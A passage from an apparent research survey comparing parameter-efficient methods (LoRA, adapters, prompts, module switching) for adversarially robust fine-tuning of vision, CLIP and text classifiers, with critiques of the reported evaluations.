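If the entries of $A$ are initialized randomly with variance $1/k$, the average of $A^\top A$ is $(r/k)I$. The first LoRA step is then, on average, equivalent to a full fine-tuning step with learning rate $\eta r/k$, which is $\eta/24$ for $r=32$ and $k=768$. Yuan and colleagues' LoRA rate of 5 is therefore equivalent to about 0.2, twice their rate for full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used 0.04 for both methods, so their LoRA rate was equivalent to only about 0.0017.

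The calculation covers only the first step and leaves out the scaling factor that many LoRA implementations use. But it explains why a learning rate as high as 5 can be reasonable, and why a shared rate could put LoRA at a disadvantage compared with SAFT, which changes the weights directly. It would offer another explanation for DoRA's advantage, since DoRA trains its column lengths directly.

The result from Lv and colleagues complicates this explanation. Their LoRA model reached 47.25% on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.1, only 2.5 times the rate Wang and colleagues used. However, Lv and colleagues do not give the value of the scaling factor in their formula, and a large value could have made up for the low rate.

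The learning rate also cannot explain everything, because the studies' results differ even for full fine-tuning. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model had 58.82% clean accuracy and 14.92% under AutoAttack, while Yuan and colleagues' had 44.79% and 22.07%. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was also about seven points more robust for the two groups that used a learning rate of 0.1. A search over learning rates for LoRA in Wang and colleagues' TinyImageNet setup would settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

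### Bottleneck adapters

Bottleneck adapters have done worse than LoRA on CIFAR-10 despite having more parameters. Hua and colleagues placed an adapter of width 96 after each MLP, for a total of 1.78 million parameters, three times as many as in their LoRA update. When fine-tuning started from a standard ViT-B, the adapters' accuracy under PGD-10 was more than 18 points lower than LoRA's.

Prompt tokens and bias terms did little better than the adapters. All three leave the weight matrices frozen, while LoRA changes the query and value matrices in every layer. This suggests that changing how the attention blocks process their input improves robustness more than correcting their output afterwards. The evidence is limited to one dataset, and on Caltech-256 the adapters did better because LoRA failed to train.

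### Selecting whole layers

*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses adversarial gradients to decide what to train, but it selects whole layers. SAFER first trains the full model with ordinary adversarial training. It then computes the length of each layer's gradient, trains roughly the top 5% of layers and freezes the others, repeating the selection every ten epochs. The final model can therefore differ from the pretrained one in every weight, so SAFER alone does not save storage the way LoRA does.

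SAFER trains the selected layers with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, which is meant to reduce overfitting.

Selecting layers by gradient rather than at random raised SAFER's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 44.38% to 52.00% with Swin-B and from 46.19% to 50.12% with ViT-S. Gopal and colleagues also report that repeating the selection is crucial, because other layers begin to overfit as training continues. This suggests that SAFT, which keeps its selection fixed, might improve if it repeated the selection too.

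Gopal and colleagues also combined SAFER with LoRA. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, LoRA's accuracy under PGD-20 was 60.70% with ordinary gradient descent, 65.10% with SAM and 70.20% with SAFER. They do not give AutoAttack figures for these models, and the PGD-20 figures are probably too high. SAFER without LoRA reached 71.95% on the same task under PGD-20 but only 53.51% under AutoAttack. This 18-point difference is much larger than the four points they found for ordinary adversarial training, which suggests that PGD-20 was a poor test of these models.

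### Combining several adversarial losses

Most work on LoRA, including the main experiments with FullLoRA and SAFT, trains it with a single adversarial loss. *LoFT* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applies LoRA to adversarial fine-tuning of models pretrained by self-supervised learning, which does not need labels. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) uses a low-rank branch for clean images but trains the whole backbone on attacked ones.

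Lv and colleagues propose hyper adversarial tuning (HyperAT), which uses four losses. A small network, called a hypernetwork, takes a code for the loss, the layer and the position within the layer, and produces the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$. Each training step picks one of the four losses at random, inserts the matching LoRA matrices into the model, attacks the model, and updates the hypernetwork. After training, HyperAT averages the four sets of LoRA weights into one.

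On CIFAR-10, HyperAT reached 85.54% clean accuracy and 50.29% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.22% and 48.55% for full fine-tuning with the standard loss. But the hypernetwork has 18.26 million trained parameters, about 21% as many as ViT-B, so HyperAT is not parameter-efficient by the usual standard.

Much of the gain also seems to come from the choice of loss. Plain LoRA trained with DKL alone reached 50.40% accuracy under AutoAttack with half as many trained parameters, although its clean accuracy was two points lower. Sharing the hypernetwork did matter for averaging. When Lv and colleagues averaged four separately trained LoRA updates instead, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 46.70%, lower than with any of the four alone.

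## Separate modules for clean and attacked inputs

HyperAT produces separate LoRA weights for each adversarial loss. Other methods use separate modules for clean and attacked images, because a single set of weights may not work well for both. Some still use one fixed network at test time. Others have to choose a module for each image, and an attacker can try to influence that choice.

### Gradients that point in different directions

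Many adversarial training methods minimise the sum of a clean loss and an adversarial loss. Let $g_c$ and $g_a$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the same weights. The usual measure of conflict between them is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g_c,g_a)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_a}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|}$$

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A gradient descent step on the sum, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the clean loss by about

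$$-\eta\big(\|g_c\|^2+g_c\cdot g_a\big)$$

If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.5, the clean loss falls half as fast as it would in clean training. At the same cosine, the clean loss rises if $g_a$ is more than twice as long as $g_c$.

In AutoLoRa, Xu and colleagues measured this cosine during full adversarial fine-tuning with a TRADES-like loss. On a texture dataset, its average over the training images stayed between about −0.3 and −0.55. They argue that such conflict makes training unstable and sensitive to the learning rate.

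The cosine can be negative even when training is going well. At any minimum of the summed loss, the two total gradients cancel, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. Some conflict is also inherent in this loss. The clean part rewards telling images apart, but a classifier that gives every image the same output would minimise the adversarial part, because no attack could change its predictions.

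In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) change the update directly. When the cosine is below a chosen threshold, they add enough of $g_c$ to $g_a$ to bring the result within a fixed angle of $g_c$. Otherwise they use $g_c$ alone. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy, including with adapters on robustly pretrained transformers. However, their main results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 show a warning sign of gradient obfuscation. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.42% at 8/255 to 70.33% at 32/255, where Auto-PGD lowered it to 44.55%.

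### TWINS and AutoLoRa

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes two networks that share all their weights but differ in batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature using its mean and standard deviation. One network keeps the means and standard deviations from robust pretraining, and the other computes them from the current batch. In the basic version, both networks receive attacked images, so TWINS does not separate clean from attacked inputs. It uses only the second network at test time. Across five datasets, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 1.21 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training.

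AutoLoRa does separate the inputs. Clean images pass through the feature extractor with a LoRA branch added, and attacked images pass through the extractor alone. With $\theta$ for the extractor's weights, $\tilde x$ for the attacked image and the shared head left out of the notation, the loss is

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\big)$$

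The bar over $\theta$ means that no gradient reaches the extractor through that term. The clean loss therefore trains the branch and the head, while the other two terms train the extractor. The last term pulls the extractor's prediction for an attacked image towards the branch's prediction for the clean one, so the branch acts as a teacher. After training, Xu and colleagues discard the branch and use only the extractor and head.

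Two schedules replace manual tuning:

- If $a$ is the clean training accuracy through the branch, then $\lambda_1=1-a$ and $\lambda_2=6a$. At 50% accuracy the weights are 0.5 and 3, and at 90% they are 0.1 and 5.4, so training moves from the clean task to the adversarial one.
- The learning rate starts at 0.01 and halves when robust accuracy on held-out training images stops improving. Training then resumes from the best model so far.

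The table shows accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at 8/255 after fine-tuning models that were adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. "Ordinary" is full adversarial fine-tuning with the summed loss, and TWINS is a version that also uses this loss.

| Dataset | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, TWINS | ResNet-18, AutoLoRa | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, TWINS | ResNet-50, AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
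| CIFAR-10 | 47.52 | 47.89 | 48.95 | 51.67 | 51.73 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.07 | 25.45 | 27.48 | 28.26 | 28.37 | 29.50 |
| Textures | 20.37 | 20.87 | 21.91 | 23.35 | 23.88 | 25.59 |
| Stanford Dogs | 8.14 | 9.35 | 10.75 | 12.73 | 14.41 | 17.44 |
| Birds | 15.66 | 15.95 | 16.62 | 23.09 | 23.71 | 24.40 |
| Caltech-256 | 38.17 | 38.23 | 39.00 | 42.17 | 42.27 | 42.63 |

AutoLoRa's gains were small but consistent, averaging about 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2 over TWINS. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of TWINS on all six datasets with ResNet-18 and on three with ResNet-50.

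The evidence on stability is stronger. Xu and colleagues tested initial learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03 on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 18.29% to 24.07% for ordinary fine-tuning, and TWINS fell to 1.00% at the highest rate. AutoLoRa without its learning-rate schedule stayed between 27.21% and 27.51%, so its gain on this dataset did not depend on the schedule.

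It is less clear whether the gain comes from removing gradient conflict. AutoLoRa also adds a teacher and a cross-entropy loss on attacked images, and either could help by itself. Xu and colleagues report that the cosine similarity rises to between about 0.5 and 0.9, but they compute it between the gradients of the two losses on attacked images. Both losses push the prediction towards roughly the same answer, so a positive value is expected. Xu and colleagues also start from a random head and do not compare AutoLoRa with robust linear initialisation, which gave Hua and colleagues a much larger gain on Stanford Dogs.

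Despite its name, AutoLoRa is not parameter-efficient, because training updates the whole extractor as well as the branch, which is less than 5% of the extractor's size. The main results also depend on robust pretraining. When AutoLoRa started from a standard ResNet-18 instead of a robustly pretrained one, its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 32.71% to 27.21% on CIFAR-100 and from 27.34% to 9.63% on textures. These results therefore provide no evidence that a small update is enough when the backbone is not already robust.

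### Switching modes with one token

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separate far fewer parameters. They train a ViT-B on ImageNet with clean and attacked images, sharing most weights $\psi$ but keeping a small set $\phi$ separate for each kind of input:

$$\alpha L\big(f(x;\psi,\phi_{\text{clean}}),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\max_\delta L\big(f(x+\delta;\psi,\phi_{\text{adv}}),y\big)$$

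At test time, inserting $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ puts the network in clean mode and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ puts it in robust mode. The table gives results for $\alpha=0.5$, with 40-step PGD at 4/255.

| Separate part | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy, clean mode | Clean accuracy, robust mode | Robust accuracy, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56% | 77.69% | 49.87% |
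| Layer-normalisation scales and biases | 38,000 | 83.63% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Positional embedding | 151,000 | 83.65% | 77.75% | 49.99% |
| Patch embedding | 591,000 | 83.51% | 77.68% | 50.69% |

When clean and attacked inputs shared every part of the network, the same training gave 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Training only on clean inputs gave 82.64% and 0%, and training only on adversarial inputs gave 76.88% and 56.19%. Which part was kept separate made little difference, so Rebuffi and colleagues separated the classification token in their later experiments.

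They have no theoretical explanation for the collapse of the fully shared model. Training one set of parameters on both losses does not always cause collapse, since Eskandar and colleagues trained ADAPT-CE that way and kept some robustness. The training attack here had only two steps, and the shared model may have learned to defeat that weak attack without resisting stronger ones. With one-step attacks, even the models with two tokens ended at 0%.

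The head in this network averages the patch tokens and ignores the classification token, so the classification token can affect the prediction only through attention, like a single prompt token at the input layer. Eskandar and colleagues got only about 15% robust accuracy from a whole set of prompt tokens on a frozen standard backbone. A single token has a much larger effect here because the other 86 million weights were trained from scratch to respond to it, so its 768 parameters select a behaviour that those weights have already learned.

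With the best setting, $\alpha=0.4$, the network reached 83.76% clean accuracy in clean mode and 52.19% accuracy under attack in robust mode. No single mode achieved both. In robust mode, clean accuracy was 78.25%, 1.4 points higher than with pure adversarial training, but accuracy under attack was 4 points lower. Under a stronger test that includes AutoAttack, robust mode reached 49.55% and pure adversarial training reached 54.15%.

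### Interpolating between the modes

To avoid choosing a mode for each image, Rebuffi and colleagues mix the two tokens in a fixed proportion:

$$\phi=\beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}$$

As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, clean accuracy rises from 78.25% to 81.49% to 83.76%, and robust accuracy falls gradually. The user picks one value in advance and gets an ordinary network that needs no extra computation. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gave a better balance between clean and robust accuracy but needed two passes per image.

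The same interpolation fails between two networks trained separately, one on clean images and one on attacked ones. Moving a tenth of the way from the robust network to the clean one cut clean accuracy from 76.88% to 28.72% and robust accuracy from 56.19% to 8.56%. Halfway between them, clean accuracy was 0.14%. The modes probably mix well because they share nearly all their weights.

The mixed tokens also improved accuracy on unusual images that had not been attacked. Across eight variants of the ImageNet test set, including sketches and corrupted photographs, average accuracy was 61.23% with $\beta=0.9$ and 55.84% with clean training.

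### LoRA modules as security patches

In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) propose LoRA modules as detachable security patches. When a new attack appears, the operator of a vision system trains a rank-16 module against it and leaves the original weights frozen. The researchers tested patches for FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and two kinds of digitally added sticker, one square and one circular, on images of traffic signs. The table gives accuracy for a ViT-B.

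| LoRA module | Clean | PGD | Square sticker | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.74% | 75.14% | 89.14% | 73.65% |
| Trained on PGD | 98.95% | 98.38% | 93.93% | 96.95% |
| Trained on square stickers | 98.98% | 75.84% | 98.45% | 75.38% |
| All five, trained separately and averaged | 59.30% | 53.09% | 52.31% | 53.97% |
| All five, trained in sequence | 99.42% | 98.82% | 98.70% | 98.37% |

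Averaging separately trained modules failed, as it had for Lv and colleagues' LoRA updates. Training each new module on top of the earlier ones worked in both training orders tested.

These figures are poor evidence of white-box robustness. The training formula computes every attack on the original weights, and Neddo and colleagues report no attack computed on the patched model. They justify the training method with Danskin's theorem, but the theorem requires the worst-case input for the current weights, which change as the module trains. The prompt tokens that Eskandar and colleagues trained on attacks against the unprompted model failed for the same reason.

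The attacks also seem to have been weak. An undefended ViT kept 73.65% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, whereas Yuan and colleagues' standard ViT-B had 0% on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation size. Every module also raised clean accuracy, although adversarial training usually lowers it. An attack computed through the patched model would show how much protection the modules give.

### Attacking the choice of module

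Suppose a system has a fragile clean module $f_c$, a robust module $f_r$ and a selector $s$ that decides which one to use. The attacker doesn't have to defeat $f_r$. It is enough to find a perturbation that makes the selector choose the clean module and also fools that module, for example by maximising

$$L\big(f_c(x+\delta),y\big)-\kappa\,L\big(s(x+\delta),\text{clean}\big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much weight the attack gives to deceiving the selector. Rebuffi and colleagues' clean mode has 0.01% robust accuracy, so a selector that an attacker could always deceive would leave the system with almost none. The selector therefore has to be robust itself.

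AutoLoRa and TWINS avoid this problem because each uses one fixed network at test time. Mixing tokens with a fixed $\beta$ also avoids it, as does Elytra, whose sequential modules all stay active. Rebuffi and colleagues use two separate modes, which need a selector, but they did not build or attack one. C-AVP has a similar weakness because it selects among class-wise pixel prompts.

*Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) did test attacks on the selection of branches. Its network has one batch-normalisation branch for clean images and one for each of three kinds of attack, defined by different distance measures. A small gate in each layer estimates the kind of input and weights the branches accordingly. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10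 was 48.7%, compared with 37.9% for the best earlier method.

They tried one attack that fools the gates and another in which the attacker picks the branch used to compute the perturbation. Robustness stayed about the same, and they suggest that fooling the gates in every layer at once is difficult. Neither attack, as they describe it, searches jointly for a perturbation that reaches a weak branch and fools the classifier there. The network had 68.9% accuracy against L2 attacks, compared with 51.0% for a model trained only on such attacks. Such a large gap is surprising and makes a joint attack more important.

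Research on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to one or a few of several subnetworks, gives mixed evidence on how much a deceived selector matters:

- *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) suggests that experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs, which limits the damage from a changed route.
- *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that the experts were much more vulnerable than the router. Attacks on the experts reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 4%.
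- *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) finds that a router made robust by adversarial training can lose that robustness when the experts are updated.
- *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ordinary PGD on the router left an adversarially trained model with over 42% accuracy. An attack that steered each video to the least confident expert was far more effective.

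The reassuring results probably do not carry over to a split between clean and robust modules. Sending an input to the wrong expert is fairly harmless when the experts give similar outputs, but clean and robust modules differ most on attacked images, where a wrong choice does the most damage.

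## Adapting CLIP with few examples

CLIP encodes each class name, usually placed in a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns an image to the class whose text features have the highest cosine similarity to the image features. It can therefore classify images for a new task without a trained head, and a few labelled images per class, or "shots", are often enough to improve its accuracy.

### What a text prompt can change

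Let $\varphi(x)$ be the image features and $t_k$ the text features of class $k$, all scaled to length 1. The lead of the correct class $y$ over class $k$ is

$$\frac{(t_y-t_k)\cdot\varphi(x)}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed temperature. Adversarial text prompts replace the words around the class name with trained vectors. This moves the $t_k$ but leaves $\varphi$ alone, so an attacker can shift the image features exactly as far as before. A text prompt is in effect a linear head without a bias, restricted to vectors the text encoder can produce. Hua and colleagues' trained head on CLIP features had no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which leaves little hope for a text prompt on the same features.

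Prompt tokens in the image encoder do change $\varphi$, as does LoRA. The paper that introduced TeCoA, an adversarial training method for CLIP, examined both visual prompts and weight fine-tuning. More recently, *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of adversarially trained prompts on ImageNet and ten other datasets, using a standard CLIP ViT-B/16 and a budget of only 1/255. The table gives average robust accuracy.

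| Prompt | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten text | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Trained text (APT) | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained image tokens | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Image and text, linked | 22.0% | 15.6% |
| Image and text, separate | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Image and text, FAP | 22.1% | 16.2% |

FAP trains prompts for both encoders with a loss that balances clean and attacked features. Nearly all of the robustness comes from the image prompts, and adding text prompts gains at most two points. The text prompt also had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, so poor transfer between datasets does not explain its failure.

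### Text prompts on a robust backbone

Text prompts look much better when the image encoder is already robust. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from a ViT-B/32 adversarially trained with TeCoA in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*. They used 16 images per class, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and attacks that included the trained prompts, and averaged the results over 11 datasets.

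| Text prompt | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 33.07% | 10.40% | 9.50% |
| AdvPT | 52.96% | 13.13% | 11.40% |
| APT | 51.06% | 20.26% | 15.67% |
| AMPT | 51.84% | 20.94% | 16.54% |

The first row is a model with full adversarial fine-tuning but no adaptation to the individual tasks. APT raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by six points, mostly by improving its accuracy on clean images. The share of correct predictions that remain correct under AutoAttack rose only from 29% with handwritten prompts to 31% with APT, as one would expect if the prompt cannot make the features more stable.

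AMPT, Zhao and colleagues' own method, trains several text prompts and mixes their text features. A small router computes the mixing weights from the image features. They chose this design after finding that four prompts of 16 vectors each were 4.34 points more robust, on average, than one prompt of 64 vectors. On Caltech101, a dataset of object photographs, mixing prompts with equal weights raised accuracy under PGD from 56.75% to 59.19%, and the router raised it to 60.12%.

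The frozen features limit the router, because it assigns the same weights to any two images with identical features. Training a separate prompt for each class also helped more than mixing prompts did. With all the training data, class-specific APT reached 22.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 21.16% for AMPT with prompts shared between classes. Combining the two gave 22.72%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a backbone that already has some robustness.

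### Robustness on classes outside the training set

CLIP can recognise classes it was not fine-tuned on, but adversarial prompt training can weaken this ability. *Learning What Not to Learn* tracks the loss of a text prompt on Caltech101 at 4/255. The loss stayed stable on attacked images of the training classes but rose steadily on attacked images of new classes. The gap between robust and clean loss also widened for the new classes.

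The paper attributes the problem to shortcuts, which it illustrates with two features. The two training classes have centres at $(1.5, 3)$ and $(-1.5,-3)$, so the second feature separates them better. The new classes have centres at $(1.5,-3)$ and $(-1.5,3)$. The second feature has changed sign, so only the first works for both pairs of classes. A classifier with weights $(1.5, 3)$ gives the first training centre a score of 11.25 but the first new centre a score of −6.75, which is on the wrong side.

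The proposed remedy trains extra "decoy" prompts to classify attacked images while staying unlike the handwritten prompt, so that they pick up the shortcuts. Another loss keeps the main prompt orthogonal to the decoys, and only the main prompt is used at test time. The paper reports substantially better robustness on unseen classes. The reason the method works is less clear, because the orthogonality loss compares text features averaged over all classes. Any component that all classes share cancels in the difference between two classes' text features, $t_y-t_k$, so the loss only indirectly constrains the directions that separate classes.

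### AdvLoRA and its clustering-based start

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly compares low-rank adaptation with full adversarial fine-tuning, though not for CLIP or with few examples. It adapts BLIP, another model that links images and text, to retrieve captions for images and images for captions.

Their method, AdvLoRA, replaces LoRA's usual random and zero starting matrices. It groups the columns of the pretrained matrix $W_0$ into as many clusters as the LoRA rank. One low-rank matrix receives the cluster centres and the other the distances to them. The method then adjusts both until their product $AB$ is close to $W_0$, and the layer computes

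$$Y = XW_0+\alpha\,XAB$$

with a trainable $\alpha$. Since $AB$ approximates $W_0$, the layer starts near $(1+\alpha)W_0$. Ji and colleagues list a value of 0.001 for $\alpha$, so the model is at first almost unchanged.

The evaluation on MSCOCO, a large set of captioned photographs, measured recall, the share of searches that return a correct match near the top. The attack was three-step PGD at 1/255.

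| Method, adversarially trained | Trained parameters | Mean recall under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 223 million | 73.65% |
| Plain LoRA | 2.8 million | 57.71% |
| AdvLoRA | 2.8 million | 76.12% |

In the reported results, a small update beat full fine-tuning by 2.5 points. But adversarial training seems to have failed for plain LoRA, which did no better than LoRA trained on clean images, which had 58.44% recall under the same attack. Ji and colleagues list one learning rate for image-text retrieval, and it may have been too low for plain LoRA.

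The result for full fine-tuning is also doubtful, because an attack should not improve retrieval. Its mean recall on clean data was 71.65%, lower than its recall under attack on either MSCOCO or Flickr30K, the two image datasets in the paper. Ji and colleagues tested each part of AdvLoRA separately on a video dataset, where the whole method improved on plain LoRA by only 3.8 points.

### LoRA with one to sixteen images per class

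Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, train rank-2 LoRA updates in both of CLIP's encoders. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, alternates between updating a perturbation $\delta$ and updating the LoRA matrices. Their objective is

$$\min_{A,B}\;\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x+\delta,y;\,W_0+BA)\big]$$

The method takes the maximum over the perturbation $\delta$ outside the average over images, whereas Mądry and colleagues take it inside. As written, the training therefore uses one perturbation for many images, which is easier to resist than one made for each image. Ghiasvand and colleagues also prove that the method converges, but the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in $\delta$, which is generally not true for neural networks.

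More examples helped a great deal. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, the version with ten perturbation updates per training step had the following accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 2, apparently out of 255:

| Images per class | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-20, LoRA trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.88% | 22.38% | 4.73% |
| 4 | 65.93% | 45.07% | 5.12% |
| 16 | 67.00% | 57.56% | 5.51% |

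Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, uses a separate perturbation for each image and gradually strengthens the attack. If $g$ is the loss gradient at the attacked image $x'$, the method computes

$$c(x')=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-(x'-x)\cdot g$$

The first term is the largest increase in loss that any perturbation within the budget could achieve if the loss were linear, and the second is the part that the current perturbation already achieves. PGD stops once $c$ falls below a threshold. This threshold declines to zero during training, so early attacks are weak. Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule for full fine-tuning also starts with weak attacks, but strengthens them by raising the perturbation budget.

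The next table compares LoRA methods trained with four images per class on ViT-B/16. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-20.

| Dataset | Clean training | Fixed-strength PGD | DAC-LoRA | AdvCLIP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 95.16% / 29.19% | 82.60% / 61.01% | 94.20% / 72.86% | 95.03% / 89.36% |
| Textures | 63.73% / 6.68% | 37.59% / 19.50% | 55.20% / 31.44% | 59.60% / 44.48% |
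| Pets | 89.99% / 10.08% | 4.80% / 3.24% | 81.98% / 44.45% | 91.22% / 82.02% |
| Human actions | 80.44% / 4.00% | 1.14% / 1.14% | 71.85% / 37.75% | 76.60% / 58.53% |

The first and last columns come from Ghiasvand and colleagues, and the middle two come from Umrajkar. Umrajkar states a test budget of 8/255 in the text but lists the same DAC-LoRA results under 2/255 in a second table. The robust accuracies for clean training also match those of Ghiasvand and colleagues exactly, so 2/255 is probably correct. At 8/255, DAC-LoRA's robust accuracy was 65.27% on Caltech101 and between 22% and 28% on the other three datasets.

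Training with fixed-strength attacks made the model fail on two datasets, and increasing the attack strength gradually prevented this. The large advantage of AdvCLIP-LoRA over DAC-LoRA is harder to explain. Ghiasvand and colleagues trained AdvCLIP-LoRA with an attack budget of 10, while Umrajkar trained DAC-LoRA with 2/255, which may account for part of the difference.

Some of the robust accuracies reported for AdvCLIP-LoRA are certainly too high. With one image per class on Caltech101, the model had 76.54% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 10 but 40.76% under PGD at a budget of 2. Every perturbation allowed at 2 is also allowed at 10, so the true robust accuracy at 10 cannot exceed 40.76%. The PGD results are more credible, but neither paper reports AutoAttack.

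Neither paper tests full adversarial fine-tuning, so their results cannot show how much robustness is lost by using LoRA instead. The 2026 conference version of *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that its method is more robust than prompt-tuning methods, including on new classes and datasets.

### Prompts optimised for each test image

Another group of methods adjusts the prompts at test time, without labels. *TAPT* makes many randomly cropped and flipped views of the test image and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then takes one optimisation step on the prompts in both encoders to make the average prediction over these views more confident and to bring the mean and variance of the features in each layer closer to values stored from ImageNet. It resets the prompts before the next image.

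TAME replaces the single set of prompts with a mixture of five sets and adds a router. On ImageNet, the confidence loss alone raised robust accuracy from 25.31% to 30.46%, feature alignment alone raised it to 57.63%, and the two together raised it to 61.70%.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, change the confidence loss. If $p_b$ is the prediction for view $b$, $\bar p$ the average over $n$ views and $H$ the entropy (a measure of uncertainty), then

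$$H(\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_b\big[H(p_b)+\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)\big]$$

The second term pulls all views towards the average, which a confident wrong prediction for the attacked image can distort. R-TPT drops that term and gives more weight to views whose features resemble those of other views. Its average robust accuracy over eight datasets was 45.8%. Averaging the views' predictions without optimising the prompt reached 41.3%, so most of the gain came from cropping and flipping. Sheng and colleagues computed the attack on CLIP before adaptation, arguing that real attackers would not know the defence.

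### Why AutoAttack looks weaker than PGD

TAME's headline result has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues report the following averages for ViT-B/16 at 1/255.

| Method | Adapts at test time | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate image and text prompts | No | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| TAME's prompt mixture, fixed | No | 25.7% | 10.8% |
| R-TPT | Yes | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| TAPT | Yes | 48.1% | 53.8% |
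| TAME | Yes | 51.6% | 54.1% |

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against the fixed prompts, as expected, but weaker against all three methods that adapt. This reversal is a warning sign that the attacks did not target the deployed system. Wang and colleagues call the setting white-box, but they describe an attacker who perturbs the image "prior to inference". Their attack formula omits the adaptation step, and they report no attack computed through it.

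AutoAttack may look weaker than PGD because it can stop at the first wrong prediction, and a crop or a small change to the prompt may easily undo that error. PGD keeps raising the loss for all 100 steps, so its errors may be harder to reverse.

A proper test would treat the adapted prompt $P(x)$ as part of the model and solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\,P(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

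averaging gradients over the random views. TAME normally takes only one optimisation step, so the attack would be expensive but feasible. The exact gradient through that step may be uninformative, because the optimiser, AdamW, makes a first update of nearly the same size whatever the gradient's magnitude. The attacker could use BPDA instead, treating the new prompt as constant when computing the gradient.

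Without such a test, 54.1% is TAME's accuracy against an attacker who does not account for the adaptation. This is only an upper bound on white-box robust accuracy, so it does not show that TAME is more robust than adversarially trained prompts or weights. Even against this weaker attacker, TAME's accuracy under PGD falls to 40.6% at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255.

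## Adapters and soft prompts in text classifiers

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, but can change a word only by replacing or misspelling it. Attacks on text classifiers therefore search for edits that cause errors, and adversarial training has to run that search or approximate it with small changes inside the network. In an experiment with GPT-2, adversarial training of soft prompts gave about 18 points less robustness to word substitution than full adversarial fine-tuning.

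### Attacks on words and characters

Word substitution is the most studied attack. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) defines it as an attack that can replace any word with one of similar meaning, often a synonym. Other attacks misspell words, paraphrase whole sentences, or put the same few trigger words in front of every input.

Attacks on text classifiers are usually limited in how many words they may change. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) let the TextFooler attack change at most 10% of the words on most datasets, with up to 50 candidate replacements for each word. In a 100-word text, this allows up to about $\binom{100}{10}\times 50^{10}\approx 1.7\times10^{30}$ ways to change exactly ten words. TextFooler searches greedily, so it can miss versions that would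 fool the model.

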